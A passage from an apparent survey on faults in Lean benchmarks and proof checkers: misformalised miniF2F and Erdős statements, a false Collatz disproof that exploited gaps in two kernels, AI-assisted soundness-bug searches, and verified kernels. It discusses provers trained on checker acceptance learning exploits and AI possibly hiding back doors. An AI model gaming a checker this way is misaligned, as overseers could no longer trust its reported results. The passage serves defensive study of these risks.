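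In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the formal and informal versions of all 488 miniF2F problems. They found mismatches in more than half and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen of the original Lean statements were unprovable, 13 of them in the test half.

In one of these, a real number r satisfies ∛r + 1/∛r = 3, and the task is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The Lean version expresses the cube root with a general power function, which follows a convention from complex analysis for negative numbers and gives 1 instead of −2 as the cube root of −8. This allows an unintended solution, r ≈ −144, whose "cube root" is about 2.62. The assumption holds, since 2.62 + 1/2.62 is about 3, but r³ + 1/r³ is negative, so it cannot be 5778.

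The next table shows how two provers did on three groups of test problems before and after the corrections, with 32 attempts per problem. "Excessively simplified" means that the original Lean statement had a significantly altered goal.

| Fault in the original statement | Problems | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | Goedel-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 8 |
| Simplified | 40 | 29 → 23 | 37 → 33 |
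| Excessively simplified | 45 | 21 → 10 | 42 → 36 |

The stronger prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, gained more from the repaired impossible problems. It also lost less on the simplified problems, because it could solve most of them at full difficulty too. Across these groups, it lost two problems overall and the weaker prover lost 13. Faults like these therefore tend to make systems look closer in ability than they are.

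On the whole test half, though, both provers' scores fell by about the same amount, from 50.0% to 41.0% for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL and from 82.0% to 74.2% for Goedel-Prover-V2. Most of Goedel's losses were therefore on problems outside the three groups. Changes in how the statements were written may explain some of these losses. For example, one original statement wrote log₂ 80 as log 80 / log 2, and three provers failed on the problem when the corrected version used Lean's function for logarithms to a given base. The models may also have seen the old wording in training. Newer systems are probably less sensitive to such changes.

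Unprovable statements also lower the highest possible score. With 13 impossible problems among 244, no system can prove more than 231, or 94.7%. Seed-Prover's reported score of 243 is therefore possible only on a version with at least 12 of them repaired.

### From English to proof

Olympiad contestants get each problem in words. Ospanov and colleagues imitated this by having one model translate each English problem into Lean and another try to prove the translation. Human experts then compared each proved statement with the original problem and gave no credit if the translation had simplified the problem too much.

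The paper's abstract describes an improvement from about 36% or 40% on the original miniF2F to 70% on the corrected version. In the full results, the lower figures belong to weaker provers, which scored 35.2% and 40.2%. The best pair of models, the Kimina autoformalizer and Goedel-Prover-V2, improved from 49.2% to 69.7% on the test half.

| Version of the test half | All accepted proofs | Without excessively simplified problems |
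|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| Corrected, usually with the answer given | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| Corrected, with competition wording | 65.6% | 61.5% |

After the correction, the share of accepted proofs fell slightly, from 77.5% to 74.2%, but the share that the experts rejected dropped from 28.3 percentage points to 4.5. One reason the experts rejected fewer is that the researchers added answers to many of the English problems to match Lean statements that already contained them, so a translation that included the answer no longer counted as a simplification.

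The last row of the table restores the original questions, including multiple-choice options, so the system often has to find the answer as well as prove it, which is closer to a real competition. The score of 61.5% is well above 49.2%, but only about 60% of the apparent improvement remains.

### Erdős Problem 124

In November 2025, Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of Problem 124, a problem by Paul Erdős that a public website listed as open. The problem is, roughly, whether every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain given numbers.

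Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, confirmed in a forum thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. But Erdős had asked two versions. The harder one is in a 1996 paper he wrote with three co-authors, and the easier one, which Aristotle solved, is in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997. Bloom put the easier version at the level of a competition problem and doubted that anyone had seriously worked on it. He speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version both times and written it down wrongly.

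Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as explaining that Erdős had left a key hypothesis out of the problem. Without it, the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. The criterion applies to increasing sequences of whole numbers that start with 1, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, .... If each later term is at most one more than the sum of the terms before it, every positive whole number is a sum of distinct terms. According to Tao, nobody had noticed the connection until Aristotle found it, within hours.

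Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the case as a misformalisation, but the main fault was in the website's text. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that the Lean statement contained an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof did not use it. Even a perfect translation of the website's text would have been just as easy to prove. A proof checker could not have revealed this, and neither could a translator who compared the Lean statement only with the website.

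*Formal Conjectures* describes the collection of Lean statements that included Problem 124. It counts faults in the source text as a kind of misformalisation, but they account for only 16 of the 291 misformalisations that the collection's maintainers have fixed. Another 23 came from conventions that the source left unstated, such as restricting a question to large n. The other 252 were translation mistakes, and 103 of those involved the way Lean represents mathematical objects. For example, one definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0, so no polynomial met the definition.

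### Theorems with proofs and statements without them

Tests that use a whole library, like those on Mizar and Mathlib, are much less prone to these faults. Every theorem in the library has an accepted proof, so each can be proved unless its translation for a prover loses information, as in Flyspeck. The theorems also don't have to match a separate English problem, because the test measures only whether a system can prove them as they stand.

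Later work in a library can also reveal mistakes in its statements. If someone had defined "even" by n = 3 × k, the theorem that even numbers have an even sum could still be proved in almost the same way. But an author who later tried to prove that 2 is even would fail and would probably look at the definition. Contradictory assumptions are discovered in a similar way, since anyone applying a theorem must first show that its assumptions hold.

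This protection is uneven, because a theorem that nobody uses isn't tested in this way. A library theorem can also be weaker than its name suggests. That matters little for a solve rate, but it would mislead someone who took the name as a description of what the prover had proved.

*Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning with Formal/Informal Statements* (2025) criticises benchmark authors for publishing statements without proofs. It points out that researchers were still finding unprovable theorems in miniF2F in April 2025, four years after its release. It estimates that one person who knows Lean could write proofs for the whole set in several months.

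Ospanov and colleagues supplied proofs with their corrected version. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who checked its two variants with their programs, report eight certified defects in each, three of them counterexamples. A statement with a valid proof cannot have a counterexample, so the two groups cannot both be right about the same text. They may have checked different releases.

Authors cannot supply proofs for open problems, which account for 1,642 of the 7,559 statements in *Formal Conjectures*. Contributors instead test these statements indirectly by proving simple facts about each new definition. Such a test would have exposed the definition of "even" that used multiples of 3. These tests and other supporting lemmas make up 36% of the collection. The maintainers also run provers to search for both proofs and disproofs, and a surprisingly easy proof or disproof often reveals a mistake.

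### Comparing two formal statements

If a benchmark already has a correct Lean version of a problem, a program can compare new translations with it. Checking whether each statement implies the other accepts far too many wrong translations, because any two provable statements imply each other. For example, Mathlib contains proofs that 5 is prime and that the square root of 2 is irrational, so a prover can derive either fact from the other by proving it directly, without using the assumption. Stronger provers make the problem worse because they can do this for more pairs of unrelated statements.

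In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) restrict the steps a proof may use to get from one statement to the other. It may rearrange the logic or rewrite part of the statement with an equation from the library, for example, but it may not prove the conclusion independently. On 1,303 pairs of statements, their program accepted 242 of the 369 that they judged equivalent and none of the other 934. BEq+, an earlier program by Poiroux and colleagues, accepted 228 of the equivalent pairs and ten of the others.

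The newer program made no false matches in this test, but it rejected about a third of the correct translations. Letting it search much longer barely helped. Li and colleagues did better by having a language model write the proofs and a second program check which steps they used. On a separate set of pairs, this raised the share of equivalent statements accepted from 65% to 81%, still with no false matches. Without that check, the model proved both directions for about 40% of the non-equivalent pairs under some prompts.

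All of these methods need a trusted version for comparison. If that version is wrong, a translation that repeats its mistake will pass.

### Review by language models

A language model can compare a Lean statement with the English problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems, most of which they chose because someone had already reported or corrected a fault. They asked about six kinds of fault in each problem. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of the faults it reported were real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87%, and 30% of those it reported were real.

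An expert who followed up these alarms would have to check three or four for every real fault. A cleaner benchmark would produce more false alarms per real fault, because more of its statements are sound. The models did best on wrong definitions and missing conditions, and worst on claims whose logic the translator had changed. Newer models now exist and may do better.

Models can also be too lenient. In the miniF2F study, an automated judge translated each Lean statement back into English and compared the result with the original problem. It approved 97.5% of the test translations by one system, Herald, while human experts approved 62.7%. The judge treated many small differences as unimportant even when they changed the meaning.

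Ammanamanchi and colleagues suggest running the mechanical programs first, then a language model, and leaving the final decision to a person. They also recommend turning off a default feature that lets Lean treat a mistyped variable name as a new variable, so that it may accept the faulty statement. With the feature off, Lean reports an error.

### Versions and expert readers

Correcting a benchmark creates a new version, and papers often don't record which version they used. For example, Google DeepMind evaluates its AlphaProof system on a fork of miniF2F that leaves out all known false statements and strengthens many others, according to the fork's project page, *MiniF2F*. A score on this fork is not comparable with one on the original, even though both are called miniF2F.

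Researchers can avoid this confusion by recording the exact versions of the benchmark, Lean and Mathlib. A new definition in Mathlib can change how hard a problem is. When ProofNet came out, Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set, so the authors wrote their own. The corrected version uses one that Mathlib added later. A mathematician would treat the two definitions as the same, but a solver given the older one must prove in Lean that they agree before using Mathlib's theorems about perfect sets, which makes the proof longer.

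The maintainers of Formal Conjectures never change a released snapshot, so that old and new scores remain comparable. They correct errors only in the next snapshot. When they audited a released set of 100 statements, they found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, three were too weak, and four were unprovable, so the highest possible score on that set is 96%.

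Those 14 faults passed review even though the project requires a human reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Experts also disagree about what counts as a faithful translation. Of the test pairs that Li and colleagues used, Poiroux and colleagues had labelled 471 as equivalent after checking each translation twice by hand. Li and colleagues accepted only 369 after their own review.

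After Lean accepts a system's proof or disproof of an open conjecture, the Formal Conjectures team adds a further check, in which someone rereads the statement to see whether it expresses the intended problem. This is practical when only a few conjectures are resolved, but a developer who reports hundreds of solved benchmark problems would have to reread every statement.

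## Tests of the proof checkers themselves

A bug in a proof checker can make it accept an invalid proof, even when the formal statement means exactly what its author intended. In July 2026, Lean and a second checker both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Programmers and AI systems then searched Lean's checkers for other bugs, and Lean's developers changed how they recommend checking proofs.

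### What has to work

The trusted base of a Lean proof includes the kernel and the compiler that turned it into machine code. It also includes the runtime system, the library for arithmetic with large numbers, the operating system and the processor that this code relies on. In a benchmark, the evaluation harness is also part of the trusted base because it converts the kernel's result into a score. The language model and the tactics it uses are not part of the trusted base.

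Anyone can save the complete proof that Lean gives its kernel and check it with a different program. The idea that a small independent program should be able to recheck any proof goes back to the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who designed Automath, one of the first proof assistants, in the late 1960s.

A second program does not help if the error is in Lean's logic. If the rules allowed a proof of 0 = 1, every correct checker would accept it. The best evidence that the logic is consistent comes from translations between logics. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 how to translate ordinary set theory into the kind of type theory that Lean uses. Werner also translated one version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in the type theory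 would therefore give a contradiction in the extended set theory, which mathematicians have studied for decades without finding one. Lean is newer than Werner's paper and its rules are not identical to those he studied, so his result supports Lean's consistency but does not prove it.

A kernel can also implement a consistent logic incorrectly, for example by leaving out a check that the rules require. A second kernel may reject a bad proof that the first accepts, unless its programmer made the same mistake.

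Finally, the harness can record a success even though the kernel never accepted a complete proof. Checking the proof with more kernels helps only if the harness runs them on the right theorem and interprets their output correctly.

### Errors outside the kernel

At least three of the solutions claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 language model, depended on a bug in Lean's interface, which shows errors and warnings to the user, rather than on a fault in the kernel. A harness that counts a proof as correct whenever no error message appears relies on the interface as well as the kernel.

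People can make the same mistake. Kurkiewicz (2024), in *not a soundness issue*, reported an apparent proof of `False` in a pre-release version of Lean 4.9.0. `False` should have no proof, and anyone who had one could prove everything else from it. A soundness bug lets a checker accept such a proof, but the discussion's title indicates that this was not a soundness bug.

Lean can also run compiled code during a proof and accept the result as fact. This is much faster than having the kernel work through a long calculation, but it means trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits, while using GPT-5.6 to review code, found a text-handling function in Lean whose compiled version disagreed with its definition in the logic. The disagreement was enough to derive a contradiction, and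 so a few-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the bug. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

The list of axioms behind this proof contains Lean's three standard axioms and one more for the compiled calculation. A harness that allows only the standard axioms would therefore have rejected the proof even before the fix.

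### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), it passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False`, which showed that the result did not depend on the Collatz procedure. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, and his colleagues posted a fix within an hour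 of Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day.

The bug was in how the kernel handled inductive types, which are types defined by listing the ways to build their members. For example, each natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. More complicated types nest one definition inside another, as in a tree whose nodes each have a list of smaller trees. For some nested types, the kernel left out a check on part of the definition.

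Ordinary Lean source could not trigger the bug, because the software that translates it for the kernel performs the check that the kernel lacked. The false disproof used metaprogramming. Its file contained a program that built the definition and sent it directly to the kernel. Some commentators suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura rejected this because an attacker can also write compiled Lean files or alter the computer's memory. In his view, the kernel has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

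The external checker, nanoda, made the check that the kernel left out, but it lacked an unrelated check elsewhere. The false disproof exploited both gaps. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the project had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, so the current version would have rejected the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

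A model that makes unintentional errors is very unlikely to trigger two unrelated bugs with one proof. But someone trying to get a false proof accepted can study each checker separately, find a different bug in each, and write a proof that exploits both. Independent checkers still make this harder, because all of them must accept the same proof.

Multiple checkers help less when they share code or design. A third checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, handles inductive types with a port of the official kernel's method, and the port included the kernel's bug. Running lean4lean alongside the kernel would therefore have repeated the mistake.

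### The search for more bugs

Before the false disproof, Patrick Hulin had found another soundness bug in the kernel with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1 describe it as less serious, because exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

After the false disproof, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, which led to six more corrections. The notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), released on 10 August, list these among twelve kernel changes. Five fix soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and one fixes a possible soundness bug. Two fix mistakes not known to affect soundness, and the other four add checks. The search for bugs continued into August, and de Moura published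 a second postmortem on the 24th.

AI-assisted searches in 2026 found soundness bugs in Rocq as well as Lean. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, describes a short spike of discoveries in the Lean kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. He writes that the earlier approach of comparing a few checkers had worked well for years, with very few soundness bugs found. The number of known bugs rose quickly partly because AI models had become much better at finding them, so the increase does not mean that the software had become worse.

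These discoveries bear on whether second checkers are worth having. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes from Selsam's search. Those cases show that nanoda and Lean's kernel fail in different places, but because they came from people looking for bugs, they do not show that nanoda had stopped a false theorem that someone would otherwise have believed.

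Searching for bugs cannot establish that none remain, because a stronger model may find one that the last model missed. The developers needed a proof about the checker itself to get a lasting guarantee.

### Comparator and the additional kernels

The false disproof contained a program that ran while Lean was reading the file. Comparator, Lean's tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors, keeps such programs out of the final check by exporting the finished proof as data and checking it in a separate process.

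This was enough to block three of the five soundness bugs in the August list. The other two, including the one behind the false disproof, were in how the kernel handled the exported data. Lean's notice for version 4.32.2 (2026) therefore warns that comparator alone did not stop the attack and advises users who may receive malicious proofs to update nanoda too. The public online version of comparator now runs nanoda by default.

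Lean 4.35.0, released in October 2026, introduced `lake check`, a command that exports a whole project and rechecks it (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). In its strictest mode, the command runs the official kernel and four others. It also runs a version of the official kernel with protected memory, which stops instead of returning a wrong answer if something corrupts the memory.

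| Kernel | Language | How it relates to the others | Proof of correctness, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | C++ | The reference version | None |
| nanoda | Rust | Written independently | None |
| lean4lean | Lean | Follows the official kernel closely | Unfinished |
| con-leche | Lean | Written by Claude under Breitner's supervision | Consistent, if set theory is |
| con-ron | Rust | An AI translation of con-leche | Follows con-leche's checking method |

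The Lean Kernel Arena, the public site for independent kernels, had 36 checkers by December. Its tests include attempts to exploit past bugs. Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, says in its plans for September 2026 to February 2027 that external checking should become a routine part of every user's work.

### What the proof about con-leche covers

Breitner first tried to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic based on set theory, so that every accepted proof would come with its own guarantee. After he had worked on it with Claude for several weeks, the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. For con-leche, Claude instead wrote a general proof that covers everything the program can accept.

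The proof interprets Lean in set theory. Each type stands for a set, and an expression of that type stands for a member of the set. The theorem is that such an interpretation exists for every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts. A Lean statement is a type and a proof of it is an expression of that type, so an accepted proof gives a member of the corresponding set. The set for `False` is empty, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`.

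This rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the false disproof, because a missing check that let con-leche accept a proof of `False` would make the theorem untrue. It also guards against an inconsistency in the part of Lean's logic that con-leche implements. The extra assurance does not slow checking. De Moura reports that con-leche uses about 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

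The guarantee assumes that the set theory used for the interpretation is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The official kernel checked the proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a mistake through, although anyone can check the same proof with the other kernels. Someone also has to read the statement of the consistency theorem to confirm that it is the intended one.

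The compiler and runtime could still make con-leche behave differently from the program the proof describes. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The two kernels rely on different compilers and runtimes, so a bug in one compiler or runtime is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in the other. The kernels deliberately share a checking method, which would normally be a weakness, but the proof covers that method.

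Running every available kernel does not protect against a faulty statement. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture that passed six kernel checks.

### HOL, Isabelle and Mizar

Paulson, who works mainly on Isabelle, blames Lean's trouble on how much its kernel has to do. Inductive types are part of Lean's basic logic, so the kernel needs code for them, including the complicated nested kind. The logic of the HOL systems is much smaller. Their developers build inductive types out of sets and functions, and prove that the results have the expected properties. Because this construction takes place outside the kernel, a mistake in it makes a proof fail but cannot produce a false theorem.

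HOL systems also protect their theorems with a special data type, whose values only the rules of inference can create. A tactic can combine the rules in any way but cannot create a theorem without them. The system therefore does not need to store whole proofs, which Paulson regards as dead weight. The disadvantage is that in normal use there is no complete proof to give to a second checker. De Moura values Lean's design for providing such a proof.

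Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a version of HOL Light with a formal proof of correctness, to users who care most about soundness. He says Isabelle has had more bugs than HOL Light and HOL4, though still few. The argument for a small kernel is convincing, but counts of known bugs are weaker evidence because they depend on how hard people have looked.

Lean's developers have been moving in a similar direction. In August, Breitner released a tool that rebuilds every kind of Lean inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the rebuilt types obey the right rules. The construction is much like the one HOL systems use. The developers are also revising the kernel's logic to make checkers easier to write.

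Mizar has a larger trusted base than the HOL systems because it includes a built-in prover. This matters little for the solve rates measured on Mizar's library, because those tests rely on E and Vampire instead. Both are large programs built for speed, and neither has a small kernel like Lean's that checks every inference.

### Hales on Lean's reliability

Hales knows the question well from Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which took about 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. He contrasts this with the AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026, which has 13 million lines and took 11 days. Nobody will read all of a proof that long, so confidence in it depends more on the checker.

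His October assessment is reassuring about the theory behind Lean, citing Werner's translations. He is more worried about the software and AI's current role in maintaining it. 虎嗅网's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么?* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, describes a "summer of Lean soundness bugs" and quotes his central question: if AI systems have already scanned the kernel for bugs, how can anyone show they left no hidden flaw or back door?

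Public review addresses part of this. People can read every change to the kernel, and Breitner examined and improved the fix for the Collatz bug before it was merged. But review would not reveal a bug that an AI system found but did not report. Other people can search with other models, and a proof like con-leche's removes much of the need to trust whoever wrote the code. But that proof is Claude's, and it was checked by a kernel that AI systems have inspected, so Hales's question applies to it too. A hidden flaw would now have to get past several kernels, including some that people wrote before these models existed.

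### What the bugs mean for benchmark scores

A public catalogue entry for the Collatz bug, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, lists every version of Lean before 4.32.2 as affected. Lean benchmark results from before 28 July 2026, including Seed-Prover's on miniF2F, therefore came from affected versions. But these versions can still give correct verdicts. A solution could have benefited from the bug only if it contained a program that sent a malformed definition directly to the kernel, which looks nothing like an ordinary answer to a competition problem.

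Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked. This makes large errors in past scores unlikely, but it is one developer's experience, and a model can exploit a bug by accident. Developers train many provers by rewarding whatever the checker accepts, so a trick that works by chance becomes more common with training. The interface bug behind the DeepSeek solutions shows that false successes can reach published results. Opinions differ on how well the defences will hold. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a $256 bet on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention.

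The known errors affect individual solutions, which researchers can remove without discarding the rest. If a developer has saved the proofs, anyone can run them through a corrected kernel and subtract the ones that fail from the score. Arnal and colleagues ran comparator and a second kernel on every AutoformBench solution, so their scores are better protected against such errors than most.

Software updates can change the result of rechecking an old proof. *The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, describes a test of the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two of the files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Although nobody had changed the proofs, eight theorems in the other files now also depended on the standard axiom of choice because Lean had started using a different library fact in the background. A benchmark therefore needs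 to keep the original software versions or an exported copy of each proof, so that a change in the library does not look like a mistake in the solution.

Size can also make a proof hard to check. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The first computer ran out of memory, and the proof compiled only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic provided. De Moura acknowledges that the current method of external checking does not scale to projects of this size. Most benchmark solutions are far smaller, so rechecking them takes little computation.

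When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people could check it with con-leche straight away, without having to trust its author or rely on the official kernel alone. If two kernels had disagreed, programmers could have traced the disagreement to a particular step and compared that step with the rules of the logic. Gopinathan did something similar when he cut the false disproof down to a short example that anyone could run.

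A dispute over a human grader's mark can be harder to resolve. Two experts may agree about every line of a solution but disagree about how much partial credit to give, and they have no fixed rule for settling it.

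## Experiments comparing formal proof with other kinds of reasoning

A benchmark with accurate statements and a sound checker can still be a poor guide to how well a system reasons about anything else. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* uses the bar exam as an example. A student who does well on it will probably make a competent lawyer, because in people the understanding that the exam requires usually carries over to the job, but we cannot assume the same of a machine.

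The prover E is an extreme case of a system that can do formal proof but little else. Without any learning, it proves 38.2% of the theorems in the fixed version of Mizar when given the premises used in the human proofs. A person who could do that would be good at many other things, but E cannot process the theorems in English.

A failure is also hard to interpret. A model might fail to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even because it lacks the definition of "even" (a gap in knowledge), rewrites 2j + 2k as 2(j × k) instead of 2(j + k) (an error in reasoning), or misremembers the name `Nat.mul_add` (unfamiliarity with Lean). All three score zero. A success can come from the model's own argument or from a tactic like `grind` that searches for the proof. To separate these causes, researchers give models the same mathematics in several forms.

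### Knowledge, answers and Lean proofs

*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) contains 321 university problems from 13 areas of mathematics, 298 of them written in Lean. It also presents 293 of the problems as multiple-choice questions about which theorem or idea would help most, and 81 as questions that ask only for an answer.

One problem is about a random walk that moves up one step with probability p and down one step otherwise, until it reaches a lower or upper limit. The original task is to prove a formula for the average number of steps. In the direct-answer version, the task is to give the formula without a proof. The multiple-choice version lists five results and concepts from probability, including the optional stopping theorem, the standard tool for such problems.

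| System | Lean proofs | Direct answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 64.2% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.9% | 58.0% | 51.7% |
| InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B | 13.1% | 39.5% | 64.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 10.6% | 4.9% | 21.2% |

GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, and Goedel-Prover-SFT, a specialised prover, have the same Lean score with the same number of attempts, but GPT-5.4 gave 52 correct direct answers and Goedel-Prover-SFT gave four. On the multiple-choice questions, the prover did about as well as random guessing among five options. These results may understate the prover's ability, since a model trained to write Lean can fail a question by not answering in the requested form. Even so, nobody could have predicted the difference from the two proof scores.

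The gap between the Lean column and the other two is less informative than it looks because the columns cover different problems. Calculus makes up 25 of the 81 direct-answer questions but only 26 of the 321 problems, and none of the direct-answer questions come from logic, real analysis or functional analysis. The Lean percentages correspond to counts out of 320, although only 298 problems have Lean statements. If the problems without Lean statements were counted as failures, the true rates are slightly higher.

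More importantly, the general-purpose models in the table wrote their proofs without seeing Lean's error messages. Arnal and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 tasks with this kind of feedback and 6 without it. In MathAdv, Yuan and colleagues gave two models up to three rounds of error messages, which helped both, mainly by removing mistakes in notation. The remaining failures were more often unproved steps or misapplied theorems.

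Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, could also search the library and inspect files. Running GPT-5.4, it proved 21 problems that GPT-5.4 had failed to prove alone. Most of the successful agent proofs were short, and only seven of Codex's proofs had a chain of three or more intermediate results. This suggests that the agent mostly helped where GPT-5.4 already had the right idea but needed help writing it in Lean. Every system the team compared by subject, including Codex, scored zero on topology.

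When Yuan and colleagues added the answer to the multiple-choice question to the prompt as a hint, the two general DeepSeek models proved more theorems, but two versions of Goedel-Prover proved substantially fewer. A prover that used the mathematics as a student does should have benefited from being told which theorem to use. These provers seem to rely more on patterns in Lean code, which English hints disrupt.

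The researchers also had experts reword 30 of the problems. One original problem describes a triangle as the set of all weighted averages of its corners, and the new version calls it the smallest convex set containing them. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six problems only in the original wording and none only in the new wording. If both wordings were equally hard for it, a split that uneven would happen about 3% of the time. Many of the other systems had a split of four to two, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more often than not. The new versions may be harder in themselves, since a proof about the smallest convex set has to connect it to weighted averages first.

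A smaller experiment in the same paper separates understanding a Lean statement from predicting whether Lean will accept it. It used "junk theorems", absurd-looking statements that Lean accepts because of its conventions, such as one that takes the first element of an empty list to be 0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 1.91 out of 2 for explaining them, but only 4% of its predictions about whether the code would compile were correct. GPT-5.5 scored 2 for its explanations, and 58% of its predictions were correct. Every snippet compiles, so a model that always answered yes would have got full marks for prediction. These percentages therefore mostly reflect the models' tendency to reject odd-looking code.

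### Written proofs and Lean proofs of the same theorems

A written proof is closer to a Lean proof than a multiple-choice answer is. In *MA-ProofBench*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked for both written and Lean proofs of 200 theorems in analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with limits, continuity and integrals. Half the theorems come from undergraduate textbooks and half from PhD qualifying exams. At least two of three independent experts had to approve each Lean statement after translating it back into ordinary mathematics.

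GPT-5.5 did best in Lean, proving 16% of the undergraduate theorems and 5% of the PhD ones with eight attempts per theorem. Three other models also wrote one ordinary proof per theorem, and GPT-5.5 graded those proofs.

| Model | Written proofs, undergraduate | Written proofs, PhD | Lean, undergraduate | Lean, PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85% | 66% | 7% | 2% |
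| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66% | 42% | 1% | 0% |

The Lean columns give the models 32 attempts, against one for the written proofs, so the table if anything understates the gap.

The weak point is the grader. In the QEDBench tests, GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38% of the proofs that experts had failed. Suppose GPT-5.5 is equally lenient and never rejects a correct proof. Then GLM-5.1's true rate s on the PhD theorems satisfies

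s + 0.38 × (1 − s) = 0.75

which gives about 60%, and the same calculation for the undergraduate theorems gives 84%. GLM-5.1 would still be far better at written proofs than at Lean. Qwen's 42% on the PhD theorems would shrink to about 6%, so its result there is much weaker evidence of a gap.

Pu and colleagues examined samples of failed Lean proofs from three models. Most of the failed proofs were unfinished or used a wrong or invented library name. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the largest prover in the study, these two problems accounted for 80 of the sampled failures on the undergraduate theorems and 78 on the PhD ones. Type errors, such as confusing ordinary real numbers with a version that includes infinity, were less common.

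An invented name or an unfinished proof can come from trouble with either Lean or the mathematics. Some of the wrong names are clerical errors, where the model cited a real theorem without its full library name. Others refer to results that Mathlib does not contain, and the model may have used one to skip the hardest step. An unfinished proof may mean that the model had no argument, or that it had one and expected a tactic to do more than it can. When Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on the PhD theorems, it usually left the proof unfinished, but the count does not distinguish between these two causes.

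Training on Lean also affects results. Nemotron-3-Nano uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, but its training included a large set of Lean proofs. With eight attempts per theorem, it solved 3.6% of the undergraduate theorems, while the much larger GLM-5.1 solved 0.4%. On this benchmark, familiarity with Lean could outweigh a large advantage in mathematics.

All these Lean scores come from single replies without feedback, and the written proofs confirm that such scores are poor evidence of weak mathematics.

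### Proofs in a very small language

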